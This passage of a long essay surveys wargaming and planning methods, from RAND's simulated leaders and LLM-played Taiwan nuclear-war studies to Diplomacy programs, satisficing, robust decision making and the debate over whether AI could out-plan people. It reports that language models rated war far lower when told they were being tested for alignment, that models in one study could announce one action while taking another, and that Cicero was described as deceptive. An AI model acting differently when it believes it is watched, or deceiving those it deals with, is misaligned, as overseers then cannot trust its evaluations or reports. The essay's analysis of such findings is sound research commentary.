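RAND's researchers did not claim to know how Soviet leaders would think, so they wrote several versions of each side's leadership, called "Ivans" and "Sams", with different attitudes to risk and beliefs about the other side. An analyst could play the same war with a cautious Ivan and then a reckless one to see whether it made any difference. This was a major advantage over human games, in which a new team changes many things at once.

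An agent could also test a plan by running a smaller simulation of the war inside the main one. This optimises the plan directly, but each further choice the agent looks ahead multiplies the number of simulations. If each side has five plans, looking three choices ahead takes 125 simulated wars for a single decision, so the method was practical only with few plans and a simple model of the opponent.

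The more serious limit was that people had to write all the rules. An agent could choose only plans in its library, and a war that developed in an unexpected way needed new rules. No one could check a rule for when a Soviet leader would use nuclear weapons, because no Soviet leader had ever used them. After the Cold War, the combat simulation stayed in use as the Joint Integrated Contingency Model, while the artificial leaders largely fell out of use.

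### Four hundred wars with one language model

A language model can respond to any situation described to it, so nobody has to write rules by hand. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington, used one to simulate a war over Taiwan set in 2030.

*Limited Nuclear War Over Taiwan* (Keay and Peters, 2026) describes work that began with a single human exercise in October 2025. Fifteen participants played four turns, starting three weeks into a Chinese invasion, when the United States was already short of fuel and precision weapons. China won the conventional fight on the island. In the last turn, the US team had nearly run out of fuel and precision weapons, and it made a limited nuclear strike on Chinese air bases and other positions.

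The researchers then gave OpenAI's GPT-5.1 material from the exercise, a theory of nuclear escalation and a technical appendix. *From Catastrophic Stability to Optimal Instability* (Keay and Peters, 2026) reports 100 runs for each of four scenarios. The same model played both sides, and assumptions such as the unity of the alliances and each side's appetite for risk varied between runs. The table gives the shares that the paper states as numbers.

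| Scenario | US victory | Chinese victory | Negotiated end | Stalemate | Catastrophic escalation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 21% | 32% | 24% | 21% | 2% |
| Larger US arsenal of theatre nuclear weapons | 35% | 19% | 31% | – | – |
| Early US nuclear strike on the invasion force | About 25% | – | – | – | 13.7% |
| Chinese nuclear strike on Guam | – | – | 37% | 22% | – |

Keay and Peters conclude that the United States needs more theatre nuclear weapons, of more kinds, and should seriously consider using them first in a war over Taiwan. They had argued for limited nuclear options before running the simulations, which they designed partly to "substantiate" their framework. This is a reason to check the arithmetic, though it doesn't make the results wrong.

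Some of the reported figures are inconsistent. A hundred runs cannot produce a share of 13.7 per cent, so that figure must come from a different total or an average. Keay and Peters also describe a US victory in the baseline as only about half as likely as a Chinese one, but 21 is about two-thirds of 32.

More importantly, they say that the larger US arsenal deterred Chinese nuclear use, because China used nuclear weapons first in about 10 per cent of runs instead of 15. With 100 runs in each scenario, that five-point difference has a 95 per cent margin of error of about nine points. There are therefore too few runs to distinguish a useful deterrent effect from none, even if GPT-5.1 is a perfect model of both governments. The rise in US victories from 21 to 35 per cent only just exceeds its margin of error, which is about 12 points. Both margins assume that the runs are independent, but GPT-5.1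 produced them in batches of ten. If the runs within a batch resemble each other, the true margins are wider.

### Why more runs don't correct the model

Heritage could fix the sampling problem cheaply by running each scenario 10,000 times. The other problem would remain. Suppose that the true chance of some outcome is 20 per cent but the model produces it 30 per cent of the time. With n runs, the typical error in the estimate, in percentage points, is

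√(10² + 30 × 70/n)

The first term is the model's error and the second is the sampling error. The total is 11.0 points with 100 runs and 10.0 with 10,000, so the extra 9,900 runs remove almost all the sampling error but bring the estimate hardly any closer to the truth.

An experiment published in September 2026 suggests that errors of this size are easy to produce. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models to imagine leading a country and rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. He described each war by five features, such as the chance of success and the number of civilian victims, and set each feature to low or high, which gave 32 combinations. Each model rated every combination ten times. He repeated the experiment with one extra sentence at the start, "You are tested for alignment with human values".

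The average rating fell from 20.7 to 7.3, and the 95 per cent interval for the fall is 10.7 to 16.2 points. Chupilkin collected 12,800 ratings, so chance explains little of the fall. Ratings fell for all 20 models, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's fell from 26.8 to almost zero. The ratings are not evidence of which version is closer to what a real government would do, and repeating either version would only measure its average more precisely.

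Heritage's method compares scenarios, which cancels out only errors that affect them all equally. If the model makes both governments ten points too warlike throughout, the estimated effect of a larger arsenal may still be right. But Chupilkin found that the extra sentence also changed how much each feature mattered. After he adjusted for the narrower range of ratings, the chance of success had almost a third less influence, and domestic support had half as much as before. For nine models, civilian victims replaced the chance of success as the most important consideration. Comparing scenarios doesn't cancel this kind of error, because the error changes how the model responds to the features an analyst wants to vary.

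His test was artificial, with an unusually blunt sentence and no details of the war. Heritage's instructions were much longer, though, and included a theory of how limited nuclear wars behave, so some of the results may simply reflect that theory. Using a single model for both sides adds to the risk, because each side's decisions come from the same assumptions and neither can really surprise the other.

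### People and language models in the same crisis

One way to look for a model's errors is to have it play the same war game as people. George Mason University did this in December 2023 with a crisis that begins when a US destroyer breaks down in the Taiwan Strait and Chinese ships block the attempt to help it. In *Artificial Instinct*, Jaffer and Jones (2024) compared a committee of human experts with GPT-4, both in the roles of senior US security officials. A human team played China and responded to each committee separately.

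The human committee threatened force, launched cyberattacks and escorted merchant ships through the strait, while GPT-4 preferred high-level talks and defensive measures. The China team backed down when it faced the human committee, but when it faced GPT-4 it attacked Kinmen and Matsu, two groups of Taiwanese islands near the Chinese coast, in preparation for an invasion. The human committee had decided not to defend those islands by force, but China's players thought it might, and this seems to have deterred them.

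This is weak evidence that a cautious program invites attack, because each committee played only one game. The China players were Americans on the university institute's staff who heard some of the human committee's discussions and knew which committee they were facing. Jaffer and Jones acknowledge most of these problems. GPT-4 is also several generations old.

More recent work gives a different picture of how warlike the models are. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides chose simultaneously from actions ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and they could announce one action while taking another. No model ever chose accommodation or withdrawal, and threats led to counter-escalation more often than compliance. Payne also cites a study by Max Lamparth and colleagues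 in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US–China crisis.

GPT-4 was more cautious than the experts in one US–China crisis, and other language models were more aggressive in another. The most likely explanation is that the behaviour depends heavily on the model, the instructions and the list of available actions. In Payne's study, for example, Claude won all three of its games against GPT-5.2 when the scenario had no deadline and lost all three when it had one. Six games are very few, and the scenarios differed in other ways, but if an analyst had run only one kind of scenario, their conclusion about which model was the better strategist would have depended on the kind they chose.

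Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) compared language models with students more directly in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*. They gave six models the same briefings that groups of students at American universities had received in four simulations run by their instructors, including one about the United States, China and Taiwan. Each group of students played one country or organisation. In each round, the group chose one economic, one security and one political action, each from a list of three to six.

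In the first round, the models picked the same action as the students between 25 and 54 per cent of the time. Three of the four simulations had a second round, in which agreement fell to between 16 and 33 per cent. Choosing at random from lists of three to six actions would give between 17 and 33 per cent agreement, so by the second round the models predicted the students' choices about as well as random guessing. The models also agreed with each other slightly more than they agreed with the students, so averaging several models would not necessarily bring their prediction closer to what people do.

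Anyone who uses a language model to predict how a government will behave five moves into a crisis needs it to match people over several moves, but here the match with the students was poor after one move. This disagreement doesn't show that a model played badly, because the students were not real leaders and two groups of students in the same role might also have disagreed.

### Diplomacy

In all these exercises, the players or programs choose moves without systematically searching the tree. Programs have done such a search for the board game *Diplomacy*, in which seven great powers compete in Europe before the First World War. Each player controls one power's armies and fleets and tries to capture 18 of the 34 supply centres. The players negotiate, write their orders in secret and reveal them all at once. The game has no dice, and no player can get far without help from rivals.

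The powers in Diplomacy start with 22 units between them, so even ten possible orders per unit would give 10^22 joint orders in the first turn. Thomas Anthony and colleagues at DeepMind put the number of legal joint orders at between 10^21 and 10^64 per turn, depending on the position. A Go player chooses from about 250 moves each turn. No program can search every joint order in even one turn of Diplomacy.

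In 2020, Jonathan Gray and colleagues at Facebook found a way to search over moves in the version of Diplomacy without negotiation. They first trained a network on about 46,000 games between people to predict which orders a human player would give. Their program, SearchBot, then considers only the most likely orders for each power. Even 50 sets of orders for each of the seven powers would give 50^7, or about 780 billion, combinations, so the program samples them. It plays out each sampled combination for another turn or two, with the network choosing everyone's orders, and then estimates who is winning. After each sample, it shifts each power's probabilities towards the orders that would have done better. These probabilities approach an equilibrium for the current turn, and the program draws its orders from them.

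SearchBot searches for an equilibrium only in the current turn and relies on learned estimates for later turns. This very shallow search was enough to place it in the top 2 per cent of players on a popular Diplomacy website.

Besides narrowing the search, the human games helped programs learn what human players expect of one another. In 2021 Anton Bakhtin and colleagues trained a program entirely through self-play, as AlphaGo Zero had learned Go. It played better than the best people in a version with two powers. In the full game it played well against copies of itself but scored less than an equal share against six programs that had learned from people. Seven players can settle into many different sets of mutual expectations, and the program had learned one that human players don't use. The same group's later programs also improved through self-play, but their training included a penalty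 for straying too far from human habits. In a tournament of 200 games with 62 people, two of these programs ranked first and third.

Cicero, which Meta presented in 2022, added negotiation. It predicted what each power would do from the position and the conversation so far, chose its own orders with the same kind of shallow search, and used a language model to write messages that fitted its plans. In 40 online games against 82 people, it scored more than twice the human average and finished in the top tenth of those who had played more than once. Payne describes such work as showing both impressive negotiation and a troubling tendency to deceive. But Wichayaporn Wongkamjan and colleagues, who ran about two dozen further games in 2024, concluded that Cicero won mainly through better tactics, and that people were still better at persuading and deceiving.

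Newer Diplomacy programs rely more on language models. In 2025 Kaixuan Xu and colleagues presented DipLLM, a language model adapted to the version without negotiation, and reported that it outperformed Cicero with 1.5 per cent of the training data. The same year, Alexander Duffy and colleagues built software that lets ordinary language models play the full game without special training, and found that larger models generally did better. These games were between programs, so they don't establish how the models would fare against strong human players.

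Diplomacy therefore shows that search can be useful when many powers have partly shared interests. Its programs had an exact model of the world, an agreed score and tens of thousands of earlier games between the same seven powers. The earlier games are the hardest of these to replace. Without them, the self-play program learned a consistent way for seven powers to behave, but did badly among players who behaved differently. A simulated war in which one language model plays every government could go wrong in the same way.

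### What the games are useful for

A war game can turn up options that planners have missed. A language model's unreliability does least harm in this use, because an expert can reject a bad suggestion in a minute, so a list of ideas is worth having even if half of them are useless. GPT-4 left some of the George Mason organisers' questions unanswered, but it also produced plans for evacuation, humanitarian aid and countering Chinese propaganda that the human committee had not considered. The committee's members said afterwards that they would probably have taken up many of these if an adviser had raised them.

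Comparing games can also show what a conclusion depends on, especially when two sets of games disagree. Matthew Cancian, who worked on both CSIS invasion studies, uses the 15 nuclear games to argue against a larger US arsenal in *What Wargames Reveal About Expanding the U.S. Nuclear Arsenal* (Cancian, 2025). He points out that the China teams knew of the US advantage in numbers but it did not affect their decisions. Keay and Peters draw the opposite lesson from their games. In both sets of human games, though, most of the teams that used nuclear weapons were losing the conventional war, or thought they were. At CSIS that was usually China, because its landing fleet sank, and at Heritage it was the United States, because it ran out of munitions. A good part of the dispute about nuclear weapons therefore depends on ship losses and munitions stockpiles, which analysts can study without simulating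 leaders' decisions.

Players also learn from the games. Two US teams in the CSIS games were so shocked by their losses in the first week that they believed they were being defeated, although the organisers thought the war was going much as expected. One team accepted a Chinese enclave on Taiwan, and the other launched more than a thousand nuclear warheads at China. Officers who have lost aircraft carriers in a game may react more calmly if they lose one in a real war.

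These games and simulations don't give the probability of a nuclear war or identify the best strategy. Suppose one response to Chinese first use leads to a strategic exchange 20 per cent of the time and another 10 per cent of the time. To have a good chance of detecting the difference, the organisers would need about 200 games for each response. With nearly six players per game, as in CSIS's games, and nobody playing twice, they would need more than 2,000 experts to compare two options at one point in one scenario. Language models could play that many games in an afternoon, but the results would show how language models behave rather than how people do. Governments still have to choose, so most practical advice on strategy concerns how to choose well without these numbers.

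## Choosing a strategy without finding the best plan

Most of this advice recommends four procedures. A planner can stop at the first plan that is good enough, change current policy a little at a time, plan a short way ahead and then plan again, or look for a plan that does tolerably well in many possible futures.

### Satisficing

Economists in the 1950s usually assumed that people can rank every possible outcome by its value. Herbert Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), replied that there was no evidence of anybody doing this when a choice is at all complex. In his alternative, the planner sets an *aspiration level* that divides outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory, examines the options one by one, and takes the first whose possible outcomes are all satisfactory. Simon soon named this *satisficing*.

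The effort satisficing takes depends on how common good options are, and hardly at all on how many exist. If one plan in a hundred is good enough and the planner draws plans at random, it examines about a hundred before finding one, whether there are a million plans or 10^50. Simon tried a version of this on two middle-game chess positions, looking for a move that led to a clearly won position against every reply. There were about 10^24 legal sequences of eight moves by each side, and he had to examine fewer than 100. Two positions are a small test, and the method relied on a player's ability to recognise a won position. If only one path in a billion leads to any reward, satisficing saves very little effort.

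Offers for a house often arrive one at a time, and the seller has to accept or refuse each before seeing the next. Simon used this to answer the objection that a seller would prefer $25,000 to $16,000 even if both prices are satisfactory. He also worked out the best acceptance price for a seller who knows the odds of getting different offers. It equals the average price the seller can expect after refusing today's offer and choosing well afterwards, so the seller can calculate it backwards from the last day.

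In an invented example, a seller receives one offer a week for five weeks, each equally likely to be anywhere between $10,000 and $20,000. A seller who rejects the first four must take the fifth. The best minimum prices to accept in the first four weeks are $17,417, $16,953, $16,250 and $15,000.

| Seller's rule for the first four weeks | Average sale price |
|---|---|
| Best acceptance prices | $17,751 |
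| Accept $17,000 or more | $17,660 |
| Start at $19,000 and come down by $1,000 a week | $17,531 |
| Accept $15,000 or more | $17,344 |
| Accept $19,000 or more | $16,548 |
| Accept the first offer | $15,000 |

The third rule resembles what Simon thought people do, which is to start with a high aspiration level and adjust it as they see offers, without calculating probabilities. In this example, this costs only $220 on average. More generally, he suggested that the aspiration level rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find, so the planner eventually finds something acceptable.

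A planner can also keep its aspiration level and look for more options. Simon gave students and friends a problem in which one choice led to either a very large profit or ruin, with no way to compute the odds. They were extremely reluctant to choose from the options given and tried to invent others that depended less on the uncertain event. He thought that more persistent people would tend to search more widely rather than lower their aspiration level. He couldn't say how persistent a planner should be without knowing how much time and effort further search would take and what it would be likely to turn up.

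The main difficulty with satisficing in strategy is knowing what standard to set. A house seller can learn what price is reasonable from a series of similar offers, but a government facing its first war with a particular rival has no such series to learn from. It may also find that every option has at least one unsatisfactory outcome. It then has to lower its standard until an option passes, and calling that option "satisfactory" means little more than that it was available when the government ran out of patience.

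Stopping early doesn't remove the optimizer's curse either. Suppose all the options are equally good, and the planner takes the first one whose estimated value is at least one standard deviation above the true value. On average that estimate is too high by 1.5 standard deviations, about the same as if the planner had estimated ten options and taken the one with the highest estimate.

### Incrementalism

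A planner who doesn't know where to set an aspiration level can start from what the government is already doing. Lindblom (1959), in *The science of "muddling" through*, imagined an official responsible for policy on inflation. The official could list every relevant value, such as full employment and the protection of small savings, and decide how much of each is worth how much of the others. The official would then compare every possible policy, from abolishing all prices to removing all public controls.

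Lindblom thought that officials could not make this full comparison, which he called the "root" method. In his account, they use a "branch" method instead. They aim mainly to keep prices level, bear one or two other goals in mind, and compare a few policies that differ slightly from the present one. After seeing the results of their choice, they repeat the process.

If a policy has ten settings with ten levels each, there are 10^10 possible policies, but at most 20 differ from the current one by one level in one setting. The branch method also needs much less agreement about values. According to a summary of the two methods in University of Utah's *Muddling Through*, the official chooses goals and analyses policies together instead of settling the goals first. Officials can judge whether one particular change, with the unemployment it is likely to cause, is an improvement without deciding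 what a point of unemployment is worth in general. Two parties with different ideas of a good society can sometimes agree on that judgement.

Choosing among small changes to present policy works best when that policy is tolerable, results appear quickly and the government can undo mistakes. Yehezkel Dror, a political scientist, objected in 1964 that these conditions often fail. If present policy is bad, or the problem is new, this method becomes an excuse for inertia.

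Small steps can also fail because the intermediate positions are worse than both the start and the destination. Sweden switched from driving on the left to the right on a single morning in September 1967 because there was no safe way to switch gradually. Guaranteeing a threatened country's security may pose the same problem, since a little military help could provoke the country's neighbour long before there is enough to deter an attack. A government that judged each step by its immediate results would then stop after the first.

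Lindblom replied in 1979, in *Still Muddling, Not Yet Through*, that a quick succession of small changes can alter policy more than an occasional large one. He added that large changes are often politically impossible because so many groups can block them. This is a good answer to the complaint that small steps are slow, but it doesn't help with the Swedish problem, where the small steps themselves would cause accidents however quickly they were taken.

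The record of US federal budgets from 1800 to 2004 fits both sides. Spending usually changed very little, but on a few occasions it changed enormously, and moderate changes were rare. A theory of small steps therefore describes ordinary government well but leaves out the largest decisions.

Jonathan Bendor's *Incrementalism Dead yet Flourishing* argues that the case against the root method has grown stronger since 1959, with better evidence on both the limits of individual thinking and the effects of conflicting preferences. It also argues that incrementalism has almost disappeared as a complete strategy, though many applied fields use its separate rules of thumb.

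### Planning again after every step

Officials who follow the branch method compare options for the next change and don't plan a sequence of changes. A planner can look further without searching to the end. It searches a few steps ahead, takes only the first step of the best plan it finds, observes what happens, and searches again from the new situation. Chess and Go programs do this at every move.

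With ten options at each of twelve steps, a complete search covers 10^12 sequences. A planner that looks three steps ahead each time examines 1,000 sequences at each of the first ten decisions, 100 at the eleventh and 10 at the twelfth, for a total of 10,110. The reduction is greater when the planner also has to prepare for ten possible observations after each action. The complete tree then has 10^24 histories, but the three-step planner examines only about ten million, because it never has to work out what it would have done after observations it didn't make.

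Replanning also corrects the model's errors as they show up. It can't correct a step that the planner is unable to take back.

Suppose a government owns an old naval base, which it can sell at any time for 10. Keeping the base costs 1 a year. In three years the government will learn whether a rival is building a fleet, which has a probability of 30 per cent. If the rival is building one, the base will be worth 40. If not, the government can still sell it for 10. (All these numbers are invented.) Keeping the base until the news arrives is therefore worth

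0.3 × 40 + 0.7 × 10 − 3 = 16

A government that looks only two years ahead doesn't see the news. It compares selling the base now, for 10, with paying 2 to keep it and then selling it, for a total of 8, so it sells now. A year later the news falls within its two-year view, and the same search would favour keeping the base, but the government no longer owns it. If it had leased the base out for a year instead, the short view would have done no harm, because it could have taken the base back.

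The example also shows the value of keeping an option open. If the government had to commit itself today, selling would be worth 10 and keeping the base whatever happened would be worth 0.3 × 40 − 3 = 9, so it would sell. If it can decide after the news instead, waiting is worth 16, which is 6 more than the better commitment. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed this kind of gain in 1974 for decisions about developing natural land.

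Waiting is worthwhile here whenever the chance of a rival fleet is above 10 per cent. The government needs only good reason to think the chance is higher than that, not an accurate forecast. But it should sell if upkeep is more than 3 a year. No government can afford to keep every option it might want.

Simon had suggested a way to account for what lies beyond a short horizon without searching that far. The planner gives each plan two values, one for its immediate payoff and one for the *position* it leaves the planner in. In the example, the planner won't sell the base if it adds more than 2 for still owning it after two years. The value for position is again an evaluation function, and the planner has to get it from experience, learned heuristics or a rule of thumb such as "don't sell what you can't buy back".

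Sometimes it is better to give up an option. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, note that appearing inflexible can force others to make concessions, and that decision-makers can pretend to be flexible to put off hard choices. Their example of a useful restriction is an environmental assessment before a construction project. Both sides are most likely to support the assessment if they believe its findings will determine whether the project goes ahead, which means giving up the freedom to ignore them.

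### Robust decision making

A rule for replanning may work well in one future and badly in another, so a planner would like to test it before relying on it. Such testing is a large part of *robust decision making*, a method from RAND. Lempert and Popper recall that the method grew out of work in the early 1990s on climate change and on the transition of Eastern European economies from communism. Their colleague Steve Bankes was meanwhile trying to work out how imperfect computer models could inform decisions about future wars.

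In 1982, while a British task force was sailing to the Falklands, sceptics at RAND challenged its combat modellers to predict the war. The modellers declined, saying that their models were for insight. Robust decision making is an attempt to draw definite conclusions from a model that nobody trusts to predict. Analysts run each candidate strategy through many scenarios, find those where it does badly, revise the strategy, and test it again.

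They measure "badly" by *regret*, which Lempert and colleagues took from Savage. The regret of strategy j in scenario f is

max over j′ of V(j′, f) − V(j, f)

where V is the score and j′ runs through all the strategies under comparison. It is the gap between what the strategy achieves and what the best of them would have achieved in that scenario. A robust strategy has small regret across a wide range of scenarios and for people with different values.

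A hypothetical island state can spend its defence budget on a fleet, coastal missiles or stockpiles of food and fuel. Each cell gives an invented score out of 100, with the regret in brackets.

| Strategy | No war | Blockade | Invasion, allies help | Invasion, no help | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fleet | 70 (20) | 80 (0) | 60 (30) | 5 (45) | 45 |
| Missiles | 80 (10) | 40 (40) | 90 (0) | 50 (0) | 40 |
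| Stockpiles | 90 (0) | 70 (10) | 40 (50) | 20 (30) | 50 |

A planner who thought peace was the most likely future, and optimised for it, would choose stockpiles and do very badly in an invasion. Missiles have the smallest maximum regret, but they fail in a blockade. An obvious revision is to buy fewer missiles and some stockpiles. If this mixture scores 75, 65, 80 and 45, its regrets are 15, 15, 10 and 5. It isn't the best strategy in any scenario, but its largest regret is only 15.

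The government considers probabilities last, if at all. The mixture scores 25 points more than missiles in a blockade and 5, 10 and 5 points less in the other three scenarios. If those three are equally likely, the mixture is better on average whenever the chance of a blockade is above 21 per cent. The government can debate whether the chance is that high, which is easier than agreeing on a probability for every scenario.

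Minimising maximum regret is a cautious standard, and Lempert and colleagues accept that it doesn't suit everyone. Leaders who think their country has suffered a great wrong may care most about the few futures in which they could win a great deal. A planner who assumes that a rival is also minimising regret could therefore badly misjudge that rival's choices.

### The Colorado River

The US Bureau of Reclamation and seven states used robust decision making in a 2012 study of the Colorado River. The river supplies nearly 40 million people and over 4.5 million acres of farmland. The analysts combined many possible sequences of river flow with six projections of demand and two sets of operating rules, which gave 23,508 futures up to 2060. They then simulated the dams and reservoirs month by month for each future.

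One aim was to keep the surface of Lake Mead, the reservoir behind the Hoover Dam, above an elevation of 1,000 feet. Under existing management, the lake was at risk of falling below that level when the long-term flow averaged less than 15 million acre-feet a year (an acre-foot is about 1.2 million litres) and an eight-year drought averaged less than 13 million. The historical record already contained such conditions, so the weakness didn't depend on any climate projection.

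The analysts next tested four lists of projects, which included desalination, reuse of waste water and conservation on farms. Each year in the simulations, the managers checked the reservoirs and the last five years of flow, and started the next project on the list when these fell below set levels. In futures with declining supply, Lake Mead was critically low in the fewest years under two of the lists, which cost $5.5 to $7.5 billion a year. A list that favoured the environment cost $4.75 to $5.25 billion and protected the lake less well. The states went ahead with low-regret projects.

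In follow-up work, Evan Bloom compared such rules with two fixed strategies. Building everything at once had high regret in wet futures, and keeping existing management had high regret in dry ones. The adaptive rules were more balanced, although they still built too little in the driest futures and too much in the wettest. Bloom also found that if the chance of a severe decline in supply is around 30 per cent, all the listed measures together will probably not be enough, and the region will need something more drastic, such as water markets or new technology.

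### Results that depend on the list

The main objection, as Bloom's last finding suggests, is that the analysis can compare only the strategies and scenarios it is given. If the island example had left out the blockade column, the largest regret for missiles would have been 10, and nobody would have thought of adding stockpiles.

The ranking also depends on which strategies are listed, even ones the government wouldn't buy. Suppose an adviser adds submarines, which score 60, 100, 50 and 0. This raises the best possible score in a blockade from 80 to 100, so the regret for missiles there rises from 40 to 60. Of the original three strategies, missiles now have the largest maximum regret and the fleet has the smallest, so a different one looks best even though none of their scores has changed. The government wouldn't buy submarines, because their maximum regret is 50 and the mixture's is 35.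 The mixture still comes first, and a conclusion that survives such additions deserves more trust.

Lempert and colleagues answer that the list should grow during the analysis. After finding a promising strategy, the analysts use the computer to search for futures in which it fails, and add those to the list. They think it is safer to include some impossible scenarios than to leave out an important one, because people can examine the scenarios that decide the result and discard any that make no sense. They also treat regret as a guide to the trade-offs, so people still have to judge which failures to risk.

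This reply is convincing only for what the model covers. A search can find a combination of drought and demand that nobody had considered, but it can't find a coup if the model doesn't include coups. The Colorado model rests on physics, known dams and a long record of flows. A model of how five governments would behave in a war has much weaker support, so a strategy that survives thousands of its scenarios may have passed an easy test. *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2025) still describes the aim as better decisions rather than better predictions. For strategy between states, the failures the method finds are more useful than its findings that a strategy is robust, because an analyst can check whether a particular failure is plausible without trusting the rest of the model.

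### What remains of the search

All four procedures still contain a search, but none of them searches through every complete plan.

| Procedure | What the planner searches over | Size of the search in the examples | What the planner needs beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisficing | Options, until one passes | About 100 if one in 100 is good enough | An aspiration level |
| Incrementalism | Small changes to present policy | 20 for ten settings | A tolerable starting point |
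| Replanning | Short sequences from the current state | Up to 1,000 at each decision | A value for the position at the horizon |
| Robust decision making | Scenarios in which a strategy fails, and revisions to it | 23,508 futures for each Colorado strategy | A model that can produce the important scenarios |

Experience enters in the last column, as precedent, trained judgement or a fitted model. A commander who acts entirely on a learned rule does no search when making a decision.

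Planners can also combine the procedures, as the Colorado study did. It used a lake level of 1,000 feet as an aspiration level, and its simulated managers added one project at a time, rechecking the reservoirs each year before starting another. The analysts tested this whole routine against thousands of futures without having to find the best sequence of projects for the next fifty years.

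## Whether more computing power or intelligence removes the limit

Writers on AI disagree about whether machines will eventually be able to do without such procedures, partly because they mean different things by "the limit". A machine that can't find the best plan or predict the distant future might still plan better than its rivals. Evidence about one of these abilities often has little bearing on the others.

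### Finding the best plan

In *Beren's "Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation"*, a 2023 commentary on Millidge's essay, the pseudonymous writer DragonGod agreed with Millidge that direct optimisation struggles in complicated environments. DragonGod added that the obstacles "seem complexity theoretic, so better algorithms won't fix them", which is one reason to expect the limit to be permanent.

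The theorems about worst-case difficulty support this claim if it means that no algorithm can reliably find the best plan in every large problem. A commenter on the post objected that people plan step by step quite well when they want to, and that MuZero searches even though it is built from learned functions. The commenter regarded amortised optimisation as one of several tools for choosing actions that lead to a desired outcome. On that view, we can't infer what search and learned judgement can do together from the weakness of search alone.

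In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the essayist Gwern thinks every step in a longer version of the pessimistic argument is questionable or false. The argument is that the problems that matter get steeply harder as they get larger, so the best planner can solve only slightly larger ones than everybody else, and that solving these brings only slightly larger rewards, which have small long-term consequences.

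The theorems mostly concern exact answers in the worst case, but a planner can often accept an answer that isn't the best possible. Gwern's best example is the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route that visits every city on a list. For 1,904,711 cities, the number of possible routes has about 11 million digits, yet researchers have found a route within 0.0474 per cent of the shortest length. Planning programs have had similar successes. On a standard airport problem with 13,840 possible actions, one program proved that no 65-step plan existed and found an 85-step plan.

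These problems have exact rules and a score that anyone can compute. To know that a route is within 0.05 per cent of the best, researchers also need a proof that no route can be shorter than a certain length. Nobody can calculate such a bound for a war plan, so a strategist with a good plan can't tell how much better the best one would be. Approximation also doesn't help in some problems, such as the treasure hunt described earlier, where a path that is nearly right earns nothing.

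Complexity theory rates sorting a list as easy and simulating quantum mechanics as hard, and both ratings are good guides to practice, as a reader pointed out in the LessWrong discussion of Gwern's essay *Complexity no bar to AI*. *10 quick takes about AGI* therefore goes too far in claiming that the theory has no practical bearing on the limits of AI or human ability. The reader suggested judging problems by the average difficulty of finding an approximate answer. This is a better standard than worst-case difficulty, but applying it to strategy would require defining an average strategic problem.

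Gwern also observes that people can change a problem instead of solving it. Warehouse robots don't need good vision if their owners paint lines on the floor for them to follow. Similarly, if a government builds a second railway line to a threatened border, its plan no longer depends on predicting whether the first will survive.

### An unpredictable world

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (November 2022), Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman, two computer scientists then at Harvard, give a different reason for a lasting limit. They assume that AI systems will far outperform today's people in many fields, but doubt that this superiority will extend to long-range strategy.

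Their argument depends on how soon anyone can judge the result of the work. A bridge design or a piece of software can be tested on its own merits, so they count producing one as a short-term goal, even if it takes months. Raising a company's value over a decade is a long-term goal, because nobody can assess the plan with confidence until the company has carried it out. They argue that people with AI tools for short-term work would be at little or no disadvantage against an AI system that makes its own long-range plans.

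The main reason is that forecasts of complicated systems get worse the further ahead they go, until they are no better than a simple rule of thumb, such as the average temperature for the time of year. Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every two days, and the forecast is useless once the error has grown about a thousandfold. The forecast is then good for about 20 days. Measuring the starting conditions ten times more accurately adds just under seven days, however good the measurements already were. (These numbers are invented, but the pattern is typical of chaotic systems.) Once forecasts are no better than the rule of thumb, a brilliant forecaster and a competent one give the same answer. Barak and Edelman therefore expect AI to have a "sweet spot" at horizons that are not too long.

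They illustrate this with two ways of running a company. An AI adviser might suggest selling a product at a loss to gain market share, and the human managers could check the reasoning and watch the results. An AI chief executive would follow a strategy that nobody could explain briefly, like a queen sacrifice in chess that only an enormous game tree can justify. They think such strategies would rarely work, because an unexpected event can make a whole branch of the plan useless. They also doubt that a sensible board would trust them.

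A reader replied that Barak and Edelman have to argue that no long-range strategy would work, because a machine needs only one that does. Another pointed out that their view seems to imply that human executives are already close to the best possible long-range planners. Barak and Edelman offer some evidence for this. In a study of Swedish men who had taken the army's entrance tests, chief executives of large companies scored on average about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, mayors about 0.6, and doctors about 1.2. They argue that if processing information were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1 per cent.

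Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who agreed with several of their other points, called this the weakest part of the essay. Executives also need experience and other abilities that such tests measure poorly, and companies don't always choose the best candidate. A small calculation supports his argument. Suppose a board picks the best of 1,000 candidates by adding up ten equally important and unrelated traits, one of which is intelligence. On average, the winner's total is 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, but the winner's intelligence is only 3.2/√10 = 1.0 standard deviations above it, close to the Swedish figure. If the same person's intelligence were ten standard deviations higher, the total would rise by another 3.2 standard deviations.

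That last step assumes that extra intelligence stays equally useful far beyond the human range, which is the point in dispute. The Swedish averages can't settle it because nobody in the study was anywhere near that intelligent.

### A growing lead in an uncertain future

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, replied that Barak and Edelman had misapplied chaos theory. In a chaotic system that stays within a limited range of states, information about the starting point eventually disappears, and only long-run averages remain. But wealth and technology have kept growing for centuries and are still far from any physical limit. An actor who gains more of either may therefore keep the advantage, so long-range planning could still be useful.

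Barak answered that one can split the future into a predictable part and noise. In Barak's view, a simple rule captures the predictable part almost as well as a complicated one, and noise does more damage to complicated rules. Kosoy wasn't persuaded. She wrote that many processes run at once on different timescales, so a planner can settle the slow ones first and work back to the fast ones.

An invented example shows how both can be partly right. Two powers start with economies of equal size. One grows a percentage point faster per year on average, and each has independent random shocks to its growth with a standard deviation of five points a year.

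| Years ahead | Typical error in forecasting one economy's size | Chance that the faster-growing power is ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Factor of 1.05 | 56% |
| 10 | Factor of 1.17 | 67% |
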